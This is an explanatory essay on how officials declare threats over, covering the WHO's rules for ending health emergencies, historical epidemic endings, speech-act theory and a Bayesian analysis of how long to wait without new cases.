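# Official declarations that a global threat has ended, from pandemics to the Cold War

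## What does it mean to declare a danger over?

A declaration of an end is an official statement that a danger, or the emergency authorities declared because of it, is over. Health agencies make such declarations about epidemics, heads of government about enemies, and arms inspectors about weapons programmes. Some declarations follow a formal test called certification, in which a body sets criteria in advance, examines the evidence against them and gives a verdict. The certifier is the person or body whose verdict others treat as official. Other declarations are based on little more than the speaker's rank. People act on both kinds by lifting quarantines, sending aid workers home or letting emergency laws lapse, so it matters exactly what the speaker said.

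### The outbreak on the MV Hondius

A small case from 2026 went about as well as such cases can. The MV Hondius, a Dutch-flagged cruise ship, left Ushuaia in Argentina on 1 April with 114 passengers and 61 crew. The first passenger fell ill on 3 April and died eight days later, according to *Death on the high seas* by Gavi, the vaccine alliance. On 2 May the United Kingdom notified the World Health Organization (WHO) of a cluster of severe respiratory illness on board. The cause was Andes virus, which South American rodents carry and which is the only hantavirus known to pass between people. Thirteen people caught it, all of them travellers on the ship, and three died.

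Health authorities in 33 countries and territories then looked for everyone the patients might have infected. WHO (2026) counted 317 high-risk contacts who quarantined and 336 low-risk contacts who monitored themselves, over a 42-day follow-up period. While 54 contacts were still in quarantine, the agency said it could declare the outbreak over if no further case appeared by 2 July (Emirates News Agency, *Hantavirus outbreak could end by 2 July if no new cases emerge*, 2026). On 2 July the last of these contacts tested negative and went home. No new case had been found since 25 May. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's Director-General, told reporters that "WHO considers the outbreak of hantavirus over" (Yang, *WHO chief says cruise ship-linked hantavirus outbreak 'over'*, 2026).

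Tedros had said only that one chain of infection had stopped, and the WHO had a nearly complete list of the people who could have continued it. His claim held even though two patients were still in hospital, one in South Africa and one in France, the virus remained endemic in Argentina, Chile and some of their neighbours, and investigators had not established how the first infection happened. A genetic study of samples from ten of the thirteen cases appeared months later, and Gavi reported that it pointed to one or a few people who had caught the virus from rodents before boarding, with the precise source still uncertain. At the briefing where he made the declaration, Tedros also reported 1,406 confirmed cases of Ebola and 438 deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the outbreak was growing by about 38 confirmed cases a day, according to UN News' *Taking the world's temperature*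 (2026).

### Five things that "over" can mean

Few dangers come with a passenger list. For larger ones the word "over" covers at least five different claims:

- The danger no longer exists. Smallpox is the standard example, and for Charters and Heitman (2021), in *How epidemics end*, it is the only human disease that anyone has ever eradicated.
- The danger persists, but below the level of an emergency. In August 2010 the WHO announced that the swine flu pandemic of 2009 had entered a "post-pandemic period", in which it still expected cases and outbreaks every flu season.
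- Special legal powers have lapsed. The United States let its COVID-19 public health emergency expire in May 2023 while the virus continued to circulate.
- Two adversaries say that they are adversaries no longer. George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin said this of the United States and Russia in February 1992, when both countries still had thousands of nuclear warheads.
- A state has met a duty to disarm. In July 2023 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning them, confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last of its declared stockpile.

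Any of these can be true while the others are false. The word "declared" in the last example limits the claim to weapons that a government has reported to the inspectors. A government that has met its duty also still employs people who know how to make such weapons. Legal powers can lapse because a date arrives or a legislature votes, without any finding about the danger.

A declaration causes trouble when the public hears a different claim from the one the speaker made. The WHO was careful about this in March 2016, when it ended the international emergency over Ebola in West Africa. It did not claim that Ebola was over, only that transmission there was no longer an extraordinary event, the risk of international spread was low, and the affected countries could respond quickly if the virus came back. *The Scabbard of Excalibur* notes that when the Director-General ended the COVID-19 emergency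 on 5 May 2023, he likewise described the disease as an established and ongoing health issue.

### What saying so can and cannot change

Some of these endings take effect the moment someone announces them, and the work of the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin helps explain why. He observed that people often use sentences to do something when one might expect them to be describing something, and he called such utterances performative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of a person with the right authority who makes an appointment by saying "I hereby appoint you." Not everything can be done this way, since announcing that one has lost ten pounds does not cause the weight loss.

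John Searle, an American philosopher who built on Austin's work, sorted such acts into five basic kinds in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*. One kind, which he called declarations, brings something about in the world. The publisher John Benjamins's summary of the paper gives declaring war as the example. Stating and describing belong to a separate class, whose point is to represent how things are.

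An official ending can belong to either class. A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is a formal global alert that the WHO Director-General declares under a treaty, the International Health Regulations. WHO's *Headlines* (2026) record that the agency determined the Ebola epidemic to be one on 17 May 2026. That alert is a legal status, which an official with the right authority can create and can end even if people are still falling ill. Tedros's sentence about the hantavirus instead reported a fact, with the weight of his office behind it. If a fourteenth traveller had been carrying the virus unnoticed, the sentence would have been false regardless of his authority. Similarly, a president can end a state of emergency by signing a document, but a warhead remains until somebody dismantles it.

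Many declarations that a danger is over both change what rules apply and make a factual claim. A court's guilty verdict similarly changes the defendant's legal position and makes a claim about what the defendant did, and the change can take effect even if the claim is wrong. When an agency certifies that an epidemic has ended, restrictions may lift as a result, whether or not the agency is right.

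Austin also studied how performatives go wrong. In a misfire, the speaker fails to perform the act, either because they lack the authority, as when a bystander "names" somebody else's ship, or because the other party does not respond as required, as when nobody takes a bet. The second condition matters for ending an enmity, because one government can announce that it has no quarrel with another while the other still has a quarrel with it. In an abuse, the act still counts, but the speaker performs it in bad faith, as when someone makes a promise they do not intend to keep or a government pledges peace while preparing an attack.

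People most fear a third kind of failure in an all-clear, in which the right official follows the right procedure and sincerely believes what he says, but the danger isn't over. He can retract the statement, but that doesn't help anyone who has already relied on it.

Talk can reduce some dangers, though indirectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Speech Acts* mention the US Federal Reserve, which can help to make economic indicators positive by saying that they are. Philosophers mostly do not count this as a performative, because the words work by changing what other people do. Enmity between states seems to work partly this way. Each side arms because it expects a threat from the other, and a credible statement can reduce that expectation. In an epidemic, however, announcing that the danger has passed can weaken the effort to end it. According to Charters and Heitman,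 critics of the WHO's handling of Ebola complained that it had ended emergencies too soon and so released agencies and donors to turn to other things.

### Two errors and who pays for them

Officials who declare a danger over can make two kinds of error. They can issue a false all-clear, while the danger continues, or a late all-clear, well after the danger has passed and while burdensome measures remain in place.

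In May 2015 the WHO declared Liberia "Ebola free", and people wore T-shirts with those words on them, but new cases appeared. In September the agency declared an end to Ebola transmission in the country, and two months later there were new cases again. In its third declaration, in January 2016, the WHO said that the "latest" outbreak was over and that more flare-ups were to be expected. Charters and Heitman, who trace this change of wording, quote a news report that there was no celebration the third time.

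An error like this first harms patients, their families, and the health workers who have relaxed their precautions. It also damages the certifier's credibility, and the missing T-shirts suggest that it did so here. But the certifier's third statement was the best of the three because it told Liberians what to expect next, and a declaration that allows for a recurrence isn't proved wrong by one.

Declaring a danger over too late burdens different people. In the MV Hondius case, it would have burdened the contacts in quarantine, who had to stay there until the follow-up period ended, although nearly all of them turned out not to be infected. In an older example, at the end of the Baltic plague epidemic of 1710–1714, the king of Denmark ordered his subjects to burn the beds and bedding of everyone who had been sick. Many refused. They had been using the bedding while sickness and deaths declined,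 and they saw no reason to destroy valuable goods because of an epidemic that was, for them, finished. It is hard to say now whether they were right about the risk. The episode does show that people can stop accepting a measure before the authorities are ready to drop it, and that households bear the cost of keeping it in place.

The same crown had also acted early in April 1712, when Frederick IV marked the end of the plague with a national day of prayer and thanksgiving and reopened the city gates while cases were still occurring. The open gates presumably helped trade, but the harm fell on anyone who then caught plague from a traveller.

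If the evidence is fixed, waiting longer makes a false all-clear less likely but a late one more likely. Better evidence reduces both risks, as contact tracing did for the WHO in 2026. Interests also affect the choice. During the COVID-19 pandemic, AstraZeneca undertook to supply its vaccine without profit for as long as the pandemic lasted, so an early end would have favoured the company and a late one its customers. A false all-clear is also more visible than a late one. A new case after an all-clear makes the news with a name attached, whereas the losses from an extra month of restrictions are spread over many people and rarely traced to whoever delayed. One would therefore expect certifiers to lean towards lateness, though the Ebola record shows that pressure to finish can be stronger.

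### How epidemics end, according to historians

Historians of epidemics doubt that there is usually a single end point for anyone to declare. Charters and Heitman complain that scholars have written a great deal about how epidemics begin and peak but very little about how they stop. The habit goes back at least to Thucydides, who returns to the war after his famous description of the plague of Athens without reporting that cases fell or that life returned to normal.

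On one view, an epidemic ends several times. It ends medically when cases fall to a level that people regard as ordinary. John Graunt, who founded epidemiology in seventeenth-century London by studying the city's death counts, considered a plague epidemic over when plague deaths returned to their usual rate, which was above zero. An epidemic ends politically when governments lift their rules, and socially when markets reopen and people go back to their habits. These endings can happen at different times, and they come earlier for some groups and places than for others. In the week that Queen Victoria proclaimed a day of thanksgiving after a cholera epidemic, eleven people in London died of cholera. Officials at the time gave thanks, accurately, for the "great decrease" of the disease.

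The medical and social sides can also diverge in the other direction. *Closure and the Critical Epidemic Ending* quotes Jeremy Greene and Dora Vargha, who describe epidemics as having a biological face and a social face, closely connected but distinct. Vargha's earlier list of questions for the field includes who gets to determine the end and "who gets left behind". The two hantavirus patients still in hospital on 2 July are a mild example of people left behind.

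Robertson and Doshi made a sharper version of the argument in *The BMJ*, a medical journal, in December 2021. They objected to COVID-19 dashboards, whose running totals of cases, deaths and vaccinations had encouraged people to think that the pandemic would be over when some number reached zero or 100 per cent. No respiratory pandemic of the previous 130 years had ended that way. Scholars disagree about whether the 1918 influenza had three waves or four, and whether the 1957 pandemic ended in 1958 or 1959. Death counts don't give a clear end date either. In the winter of 1928–29, well after any date proposed for the end of the 1918 pandemic, the same virus was associated with more than 100,000 excess deaths in the United States, which then had a third of its present population. Robertson and Doshi concluded that COVID-19 would end gradually and unevenly, as people turned their attention to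 other things, and that neither herd immunity nor an official declaration would mark the end.

Colin Bannon, a retired general practitioner, replied in *Previous pandemics* (2022) that Robertson and Doshi were right to expect no grand announcement, but that comparing COVID-19 with earlier pandemics was "fraught with difficulty". An announcement did come in May 2023. It ended an alert, and it would be hard to show that it ended anything else, so their forecast holds up fairly well on the main point.

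Historical evidence shows that people often stop living as though there were an epidemic before its end is proclaimed, but rules and contracts still need an official ending. Somebody had to tell the last 54 contacts of the MV Hondius that they could go home, and a promise to sell at cost "for the duration of the pandemic" means little unless someone can say when the pandemic is over. Charters and Heitman claim only that a declaration is one part of an ending and is not enough by itself.

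The social test also doesn't work equally well for every threat. Londoners could judge an epidemic by the city's count of deaths, and if they grew used to a certain number, they knew roughly what they were accepting. There is no such count for a hidden stock of weapons. People may stop worrying about it because it is gone or because nothing has happened lately, and an observer can't tell which.

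## How does the World Health Organization end a global health emergency?

Ending a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is a legal act under the International Health Regulations, which set out who may do it and on what grounds. Nearly every country is a party to them. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the WHO's member states, adopted the latest amendments in June 2024, and they took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025.

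### The rules for ending a PHEIC

An event is a PHEIC if it is extraordinary, puts other countries at risk through the international spread of disease, and may require a coordinated international response. *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) has Declared Twice in 2014* quotes the full definition. Under Article 12(5), a PHEIC has now ended when it "no longer meets the relevant definition". Because an event must meet all three conditions, the emergency is over as soon as one of them fails.

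Negotiators added this test only in 2024. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) gives the amended wording. The earlier article provided for a decision once the Director-General had consulted the affected country and considered the emergency over, but it gave no criterion for judging that. Before applying the test, the Director-General must now weigh reports from the affected countries, expert advice, scientific evidence, the risk of international spread, and the risks to health and international traffic. The test still sets no number of cases or deaths and no required period without new infections. It is a loose form of certification, because the criteria are set in advance but leave much to judgement.

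The experts sit on an Emergency Committee, which the Director-General assembles from a standing roster for each event. It should include at least one person nominated by an affected country. Affected governments may propose ending the emergency and present their case to the committee, but they can't postpone the meeting to do so. The committee gives its views, and the Director-General makes the final decision under Article 49. Nobody can veto that decision, including the affected countries. He must send it to every party with the committee's membership and views, so other governments can see whether he followed the advice.

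Some of the WHO's advice can remain in force after an emergency ends. During a PHEIC the Director-General issues non-binding temporary recommendations on measures such as screening travellers and tracing contacts. They expire after three months unless he extends them. Under Article 15 he may also extend them or issue new ones after the emergency has ended, to prevent the disease from coming back or to detect it quickly if it does. For a problem that will last for years, he can instead issue standing recommendations after taking advice from a separate Review Committee. The WHO first used that mechanism in 2023 (ASIL Insights, 2024), eighteen years after the Assembly created it.

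Article 15 also bars temporary recommendations from continuing beyond the second World Health Assembly after the declaration they relate to. The Assembly meets once a year, so the limit falls between about one and two years after the declaration. The WHO has gone well past this limit. It issued temporary recommendations on COVID-19 more than three years after declaring that emergency, and it is still extending those on polio after twelve years. One could defend this by treating each finding that an emergency continues as a new declaration, but the limit would then have little effect.

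### The pandemic emergency level

The 2024 amendments also created a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency, which grew out of confusion in 2020. Tedros declared COVID-19 a PHEIC on 30 January 2020 and called it a pandemic on 11 March, but the word "pandemic" had no legal status under the Regulations. The term came from the WHO's influenza guidance, as Zhang and Guo explain in *To tier or not to tier* (2025). Even so, a review committee later found that most countries had substantially stepped up their response only after they heard the word "pandemic".

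A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC that a communicable disease has caused and that meets four further conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves the whole of government and society.

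The Director-General decides whether an event qualifies as a pandemic emergency using the same procedure as for an ordinary PHEIC. Zhang and Guo interpret the pandemic emergency as lasting as long as the underlying PHEIC. The phrase "relevant definition" in Article 12(5) seems to allow another reading, in which the Director-General could end the pandemic emergency but keep the PHEIC. That would make sense for a disease that no longer overwhelms hospitals but is still spreading abroad in an unusual way. Nobody has had to settle the question yet. The first new PHEIC after the change, over Ebola in May 2026, did not qualify as a pandemic emergency.

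The decision to end an emergency may come to matter more. The World Health Assembly adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025, and according to Zhang and Guo, a pandemic emergency would trigger its main provisions on sharing technology, pathogen samples and medical supplies. Once contracts and duties depend on an alert, some parties gain when it ends and others gain if it continues, as AstraZeneca and its customers did during COVID-19.

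### Nine emergencies and seven endings

The WHO Director-General declared the first public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) over the new H1N1 influenza on 25 April 2009, after a meeting of the Emergency Committee, according to *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*. WHO has declared eight more since.

| Emergency | Start | End | Stated ground for ending |
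|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 | The virus had largely run its course and was behaving like seasonal influenza |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | Still in force | None |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 | Transmission no longer extraordinary, low risk of international spread, countries able to respond to new cases |
| Zika and related birth defects | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 | Research had established the link between the virus and the defects; the disease now needed a long-term programme |
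| Ebola, eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 | The outbreak had ended |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 | Falling deaths and hospital admissions, high immunity, no longer unusual or unexpected |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 | A sustained fall in cases, with no change in how severe the disease was |
| Mpox, second emergency | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 | A sustained fall in cases and deaths, better understanding of how the disease spreads |
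| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus) | 17 May 2026 | Still in force | None |

Of the seven endings, only that of the 2019 Ebola emergency came after the outbreak itself was over. The Congolese government declared the outbreak over on 25 June 2020, and the WHO ended the emergency the next day. The West African emergency ended while Guinea was still dealing with a small cluster of new cases. The Zika emergency ended largely because scientists had answered the question that prompted it in early 2016, which was whether the virus was responsible for a cluster of babies born with abnormally small heads. By November researchers had established that it was, and although the disease remained serious, the WHO no longer saw it as an emergency.

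Mpox is the only disease on the list for which the WHO ended one emergency and had to declare another for a closely related strain within two years. The first alert concerned a strain that had spread mainly among men who have sex with men, in dozens of countries that had rarely seen mpox before. Cases had fallen steeply by May 2023, when the WHO ended the emergency. That same year, suspected cases of a different strain rose to a record in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the spread of a new variant from there led to the second alert in August 2024. The 2023 decision was accurate about the epidemic that had prompted the first alert, but it did not mean that mpox was under control worldwide.

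### COVID-19 from January to May 2023

The 15 members of the COVID-19 committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 but could not agree on whether to recommend an alert. They met again on 30 January and recommended one, and the declaration followed. Jee (2020), who was a member of the committee, describes these meetings in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*.

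Three years later, on 27 January 2023, the committee advised Tedros to keep the alert in force, and he agreed. Its members thought the pandemic was probably at a transition point. Infection and vaccination had given much of the world's population some immunity, but governments had reported more than 170,000 deaths in the previous eight weeks. The committee also asked WHO staff what would happen to emergency approvals of vaccines and tests if the alert ended.

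The committee next met on 4 May, by video, for five hours. According to WHO's account of the meeting (WHO 2023), the staff answered that vaccines and tests with an existing emergency listing would keep it, because the Director-General could continue authorising the procedure without a PHEIC. Most of the drugs used against COVID-19 already had licences for other illnesses. Covax, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, would continue to deliver paid-for doses through 2023. By then, health services had given 13.3 billion doses, and 82 per cent of adults over 60 had completed a first course.

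The members gave several reasons for ending the emergency. Deaths and admissions to hospitals and intensive care were falling, immunity was high, and the variants in circulation did not seem to cause more severe disease than earlier ones. The members then went through the three conditions in the definition and concluded that the virus would continue to circulate widely and evolve, but was "no longer an unusual or unexpected event". The emergency ended mainly because COVID-19 was no longer extraordinary. The published account contains no finding that the virus had stopped spreading between countries, and WHO staff still rated the global risk as high.

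Tedros told the committee that countries were sending the WHO much less information than before, which weakened the evidence. Poorer counting could have caused some of the decline in reported deaths, but probably not most of it. The January figure works out at about 21,000 reported deaths a week. When Tedros announced his decision on 5 May, he told reporters that "last week, COVID-19 claimed a life every three minutes", which is about 3,400 a week. Reporting would have had to collapse within three months to account for the whole sixfold drop, and hospitals were seeing the same trend.

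Tedros used that figure as a warning. While declaring the global health emergency over, he said COVID-19 was still a global health threat. He said the worst thing a country could do was to treat the news as a reason to drop its guard or dismantle the systems it had built, and that he would not hesitate to reconvene the committee if the situation worsened. He also issued seven temporary recommendations, asking governments, among other things, to keep reporting deaths and new variants, add COVID-19 vaccination to their routine programmes, continue lifting travel restrictions, and stop requiring proof of vaccination from travellers. The United States let its domestic emergency lapse six days later, under separate laws.

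No Director-General has had to reinstate the alert since, so the decision was not a false all-clear on its own terms. But someone who heard only the first half of the announcement could have come away believing something Tedros had explicitly rejected.

### Polio and the Ebola emergency of 2026

When Tedros ended the COVID-19 emergency, the polio emergency had been in place for exactly nine years. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, had declared it on 5 May 2014 with the stated aim of protecting progress against the disease. Worldwide cases had fallen from 350,000 in 1988 to just over 400 in 2013, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *To Protect Progress, WHO Declares Polio Spread Public Health Emergency* (2014).

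Case numbers have since fallen further. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* reported 15 new cases of wild polio between June and October 2025, and its *Statement of the forty-fourth meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reported nine more by the following March. The committee met for the forty-fifth time in May 2026, and the Director-General extended the recommendations again, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*.

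Polio, with a few dozen wild cases a year, is therefore a global emergency, while COVID-19 stopped being one when it was still killing thousands of people a week. This can fit the definition, because whether an event is extraordinary depends on what people expect and are trying to achieve. Governments have promised to eradicate polio, and the WHO has already certified two of its three wild strains as eradicated. A case that crosses a border can undo years of work. No government expects to eradicate COVID-19, so its continued spread is unsurprising. It is harder to explain how polio's spread can still be extraordinary after 45 meetings of the emergency committee.

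The Ebola emergency of 2026 started much faster. On 16 May the Democratic Republic of the Congo had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Ituri province, and two travellers from the country had tested positive in Kampala, Uganda. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, which is related to the better-known Ebola virus but had no approved vaccine or treatment. Eight of the first 13 samples were positive, which suggested that many more people were infected than anyone had counted. Tedros declared a PHEIC the next day, for reasons set out in WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

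The Director-General declared the emergency before a committee had met, which had not happened in any of the eight earlier cases. Article 12(2) allows this if the affected countries agree that there is an emergency, and both did. The Director-General then needs the committee's views only on the recommendations. If the countries disagree with him for more than 48 hours, he has to follow the full committee procedure. The committee met on 19 May and supported the decision, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Article 12(5) has no comparable shortcut for ending an emergency, and there seems to be little need for one.

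The early samples proved a good guide. By 26 August there were 5,794 confirmed cases and 2,786 deaths, according to WHO's regular bulletins, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) praised Uganda for quickly controlling its outbreak and called the growth of the epidemic across the border a matter of "grave concern". The committee met for a third time on 17 November, and the next day Tedros again determined that the emergency continued. A week later he issued new recommendations that called for faster trials of vaccines and treatments, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026).

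As of 2 December, WHO had counted 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, and transmission was continuing in 44 of the 69 health zones the disease had reached. By WHO's successive totals, confirmed cases rose by about 80 a day between early July and late August, 70 a day from then until mid-November, and 62 a day over the next two weeks. The slowdown might be the start of a decline, or it might reflect cases that health workers are missing because fighting in the area keeps them from reaching patients. They were following up 79 to 84 per cent of known contacts each week, against a target of 95 per cent. WHO reported that 452 of the 720 deaths in the three weeks before 17 November occurred outside treatment centres. The agency has no list of contacts in eastern Congo comparable to the one it had for the MV Hondius.

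In November, Kenya and Nigeria, which also had cases, began a 42-day countdown to declaring their outbreaks over. Neither declaration would end the PHEIC, because ending it depends on the whole epidemic. But the PHEIC could end before the last Congolese patient recovers, as the West African precedent shows.

### Criticisms of the system

Critics have complained for years that a PHEIC is either on or off. In January 2020 the WHO had no official way to express serious concern about the new coronavirus without declaring a full emergency, and a week passed between the committee's inconclusive first meeting and the declaration. Tedros and the committee both objected to having only two options. Some governments proposed a traffic-light system, and others wanted alerts for single regions. Negotiators reduced these proposals to an "early action alert" and then dropped it, and the only new level governments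 accepted was the one above a PHEIC.

Zhang and Guo think the negotiators were right. They argue that the usual problem is inaction, which another alert level would not fix. Even a full emergency alert for mpox in 2022 did not secure fair access to vaccines, and the WHO already publishes bulletins on outbreaks that fall short of an emergency. Their argument is persuasive about starting an alert but less so about ending one, because an alert stops on a single day while the danger declines over months. Temporary and standing recommendations partly address this by letting the WHO keep advising governments after an alert ends. But they get far less attention than the announcement of the ending, and a lower level with a recognisable name might have helped the public understand what Tedros tried to explain in May 2023.

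The definition is also loose. Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein (2025), in *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, analysed 101 committee statements and called for a new standard interpretation of the criteria and clearer communication from the committees. The contrast between polio and COVID-19 supports them, because "extraordinary" evidently means different things for the two diseases. The usual reply, which governments gave when they negotiated the definition of a pandemic emergency, is that emergencies are uncertain and a strict test could delay the response. That is a good reason to leave the criteria for starting an alert vague. But by the time an emergency is ending, officials normally have months of data and can wait for more, so they could state in advance what they expect to see before they lift it. The WHO could do this for each emergency without amending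 the Regulations.

A Director-General can act without the committee's backing, because the Regulations make the committee an advisory body. Tedros did so in July 2022, when he declared mpox an emergency after the committee had split, with nine members against and six in favour. Some saw this as a politician overruling scientists, though one named official who answers for the decision may be easier to hold to account than fifteen advisers whose deliberations are confidential. *From PHEIC to PHECs* describes long-running complaints about who sits on the committees and how they apply the criteria. The Director-General's power has so far favoured caution, since no Director-General has ended an emergency against the committee's advice, although nothing in the Regulations prevents it.

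The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's health agency, now also declares health emergencies. It declared one over mpox in August 2024, a day before the WHO did, and kept it in force when the WHO ended the global emergency in September 2025. Both decisions could be right, because a disease may remain an emergency for one continent after the risk to others has fallen.

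The criticism that is hardest to dismiss is that the WHO keeps some alerts in force to hold attention. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (2023) says the status allows a faster response and emergency funding, and a campaign that depends on donors has an obvious reason to want to keep it. Attention may also have played some part in the COVID-19 decision. At several meetings, the committee discussed the benefits and drawbacks of "maintaining the PHEIC", which is a different question from whether COVID-19 still met the definition.

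An alert exists to mobilise people, so WHO advisers have good reason to consider the effects of removing it. Dropping the polio alert with a few countries still infected could do far more harm than keeping it. But if an alert can stay on because it is useful, the public learns less about the danger from its continuation or its eventual end. The 2024 test should help, since a Director-General must now connect an ending to the definition, but he isn't obliged to end an alert as soon as the definition stops fitting.

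### Which countries the verdict reaches

The amended Regulations were in force for 182 of 196 parties when the polio committee first met under them in October 2025, according to WHO. Eleven countries had rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven did so because their parliaments had to approve the changes first, and they intended to withdraw the rejection afterwards. The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, seem to have had political objections, mainly that the Regulations interfere with national sovereignty. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia had until September 2026 because they had earlier refused a change that shortened the timetable.

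The older text still applies to countries that rejected the amendments. It already allowed the Director-General to declare and end a PHEIC, so an ending has the same standing in those countries as in the ones that accepted the amendments. A difference would arise if he declared a pandemic emergency, a level of alert that the rejecting countries have not accepted, but the immediate effect might be small because his recommendations are not binding.

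The United States went further, giving notice in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO and leaving a year later. A country can be a party to the Regulations without belonging to the WHO, as the Holy See and Liechtenstein are, but it is less clear whether the United States still considers itself bound by them. Americans can still read WHO declarations, and American officials were always free to disagree with them.

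The Director-General decides whether an emergency has ended largely from what governments tell him. The Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* lists the duties of parties to the regulations, which include reporting public health events and maintaining an office to communicate with the WHO. If a large country with busy airports reports late or not at all, he can still announce that a disease has stopped spreading internationally, but he will have less evidence for it.

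## How long must no new cases appear before an outbreak can be called over?

In November 2026, Kenya and Nigeria began 42-day countdowns under a rule that the WHO recommends for every Ebola outbreak. Health authorities may declare an outbreak over once 42 days have passed without a new case. This is twice the longest incubation period for Ebola, which is about 21 days.

### Where the 42 days come from

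The waiting period starts when the last known patient no longer poses a risk to others. *A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak* (Djaafara, Imai and colleagues, 2020) dates this to the day of the patient's second negative blood test for the virus or, if the patient died, the day of a safe burial.

The 42-day wait covers two incubation periods. One would be enough if health workers knew of every infected person. *Estimation of end-of-outbreak probabilities* (Plank, Hart and colleagues, 2025) explains that the second is included because health workers might miss one generation of cases but are unlikely to miss two in a row. The WHO also recommends 90 days of enhanced surveillance after the declaration, so the full sequence lasts 132 days, although the public mostly hears about the first 42.

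Authorities have used the same doubling for Marburg virus in Uganda and for MERS, a respiratory disease, in South Korea. Other outbreaks have ended under different rules. South Sudan declared its cholera outbreak over in 2018 after seven weeks without a new case, and Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared their yellow fever outbreaks over after six months without one. In Nigeria's meningitis outbreak of 2016–17, cases only had to stay below an alert threshold for eight weeks, not reach zero.

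A fixed number of days is easy to apply and for outsiders to check, which matters when a government wants to declare an outbreak over early. But it doesn't account for how thoroughly anyone is looking for new cases. The same 42 days apply to a handful of cases with a complete list of contacts and to an epidemic in a war zone.

### What silence proves

A period without new cases is evidence that an outbreak has ended only to the extent that somebody would have noticed a case if there had been one. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a way to calculate how strong this evidence is.

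Suppose that when the last known patient recovers, officials think there is a probability p that the disease is still spreading undetected. The time that follows is divided into equal periods, and d is the chance of detecting the spread in any one period if it is still happening. The chance of missing it for n periods in a row is then (1 − d)^n. If the outbreak is over, the chance of seeing no new cases is 1.

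There are therefore two ways to arrive at n silent periods. Either the disease was spreading and nobody noticed, which has probability p(1 − d)^n, or the outbreak had ended, which has probability 1 − p. The probability of hidden spread after n silent periods is the first of these as a share of the total:

p(1 − d)^n / [p(1 − d)^n + 1 − p]

Suppose there is an even chance that a disease is still spreading undetected, and four periods then pass without a reported case. In a place where each period had a 50 per cent chance of revealing any hidden spread, the probability that the disease is still spreading falls to about 6 per cent. In a place where each period had only a 10 per cent chance, it is still about 40 per cent. Officials in both places would report the same length of time without cases, but those in the second would have far less reason to believe that the outbreak was over.

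The Ebola rule amounts to two 21-day periods without a new case. If the chance of hidden spread is 50 per cent at the start, each period would need about a 77 per cent chance of revealing any such spread to bring that down to 5 per cent by the end. That seems achievable where health workers have traced nearly every contact, though the starting chance there would be well below 50 per cent anyway. It seems optimistic where families hide the sick or armed groups keep health workers out.

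The formula makes two simplifications that skew its estimate of the remaining risk in opposite directions. It assumes that hidden spread continues until somebody finds it, but real chains of infection often die out unnoticed, so the true risk can fall faster than estimated. It also assumes that each period brings a fresh chance of detection. If health workers are missing cases because they never visit a particular district, ten weeks without a reported case there are hardly more reassuring than one, and the true risk can fall more slowly than estimated.

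Officials may also not know how good their surveillance is. Suppose they think d is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1. After ten periods with no detected cases, the probability of hidden spread is about 15 per cent. Using the average, 0.3, would give only 3 per cent. That figure is too low because surveillance with a d of 0.5 would almost certainly have found the disease by then, so if the disease is still spreading, d is probably 0.1.

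### When to stop waiting

However long the silence lasts, the probability of hidden spread never reaches zero, so somebody has to decide when it is low enough. One more period of waiting does some good only if the disease is still spreading and that period reveals it. Officials should therefore keep waiting as long as

(remaining probability of hidden spread) × d × (loss from a false all-clear) > (cost of waiting one more period)

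The probability of hidden spread falls with every period without new cases. Once waiting another period would do more harm than it is expected to prevent, the same is true of every later period, so officials can safely decide one period at a time whether to keep waiting. The table assumes an even chance of hidden spread at the start and that a false all-clear would do 100 times as much damage as waiting one more period.

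| Chance that a period reveals hidden spread (d) | Risk after 4 silent periods | Periods to wait | Risk left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 6 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 21 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 49% | 0 | 50% |

With poor surveillance, officials wait more than three times as long and still finish with a higher risk, because each extra period without a case provides so little evidence that the outbreak is over. The last row correctly has them stop at once, with even odds that the outbreak is over, because waiting achieves almost nothing if nobody is likely to notice a case. The money would be better spent on improving surveillance.

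Officials can lift a burdensome restriction because it is no longer worthwhile, but that alone doesn't justify announcing that the outbreak is over. They can admit that they don't know whether the disease has gone.

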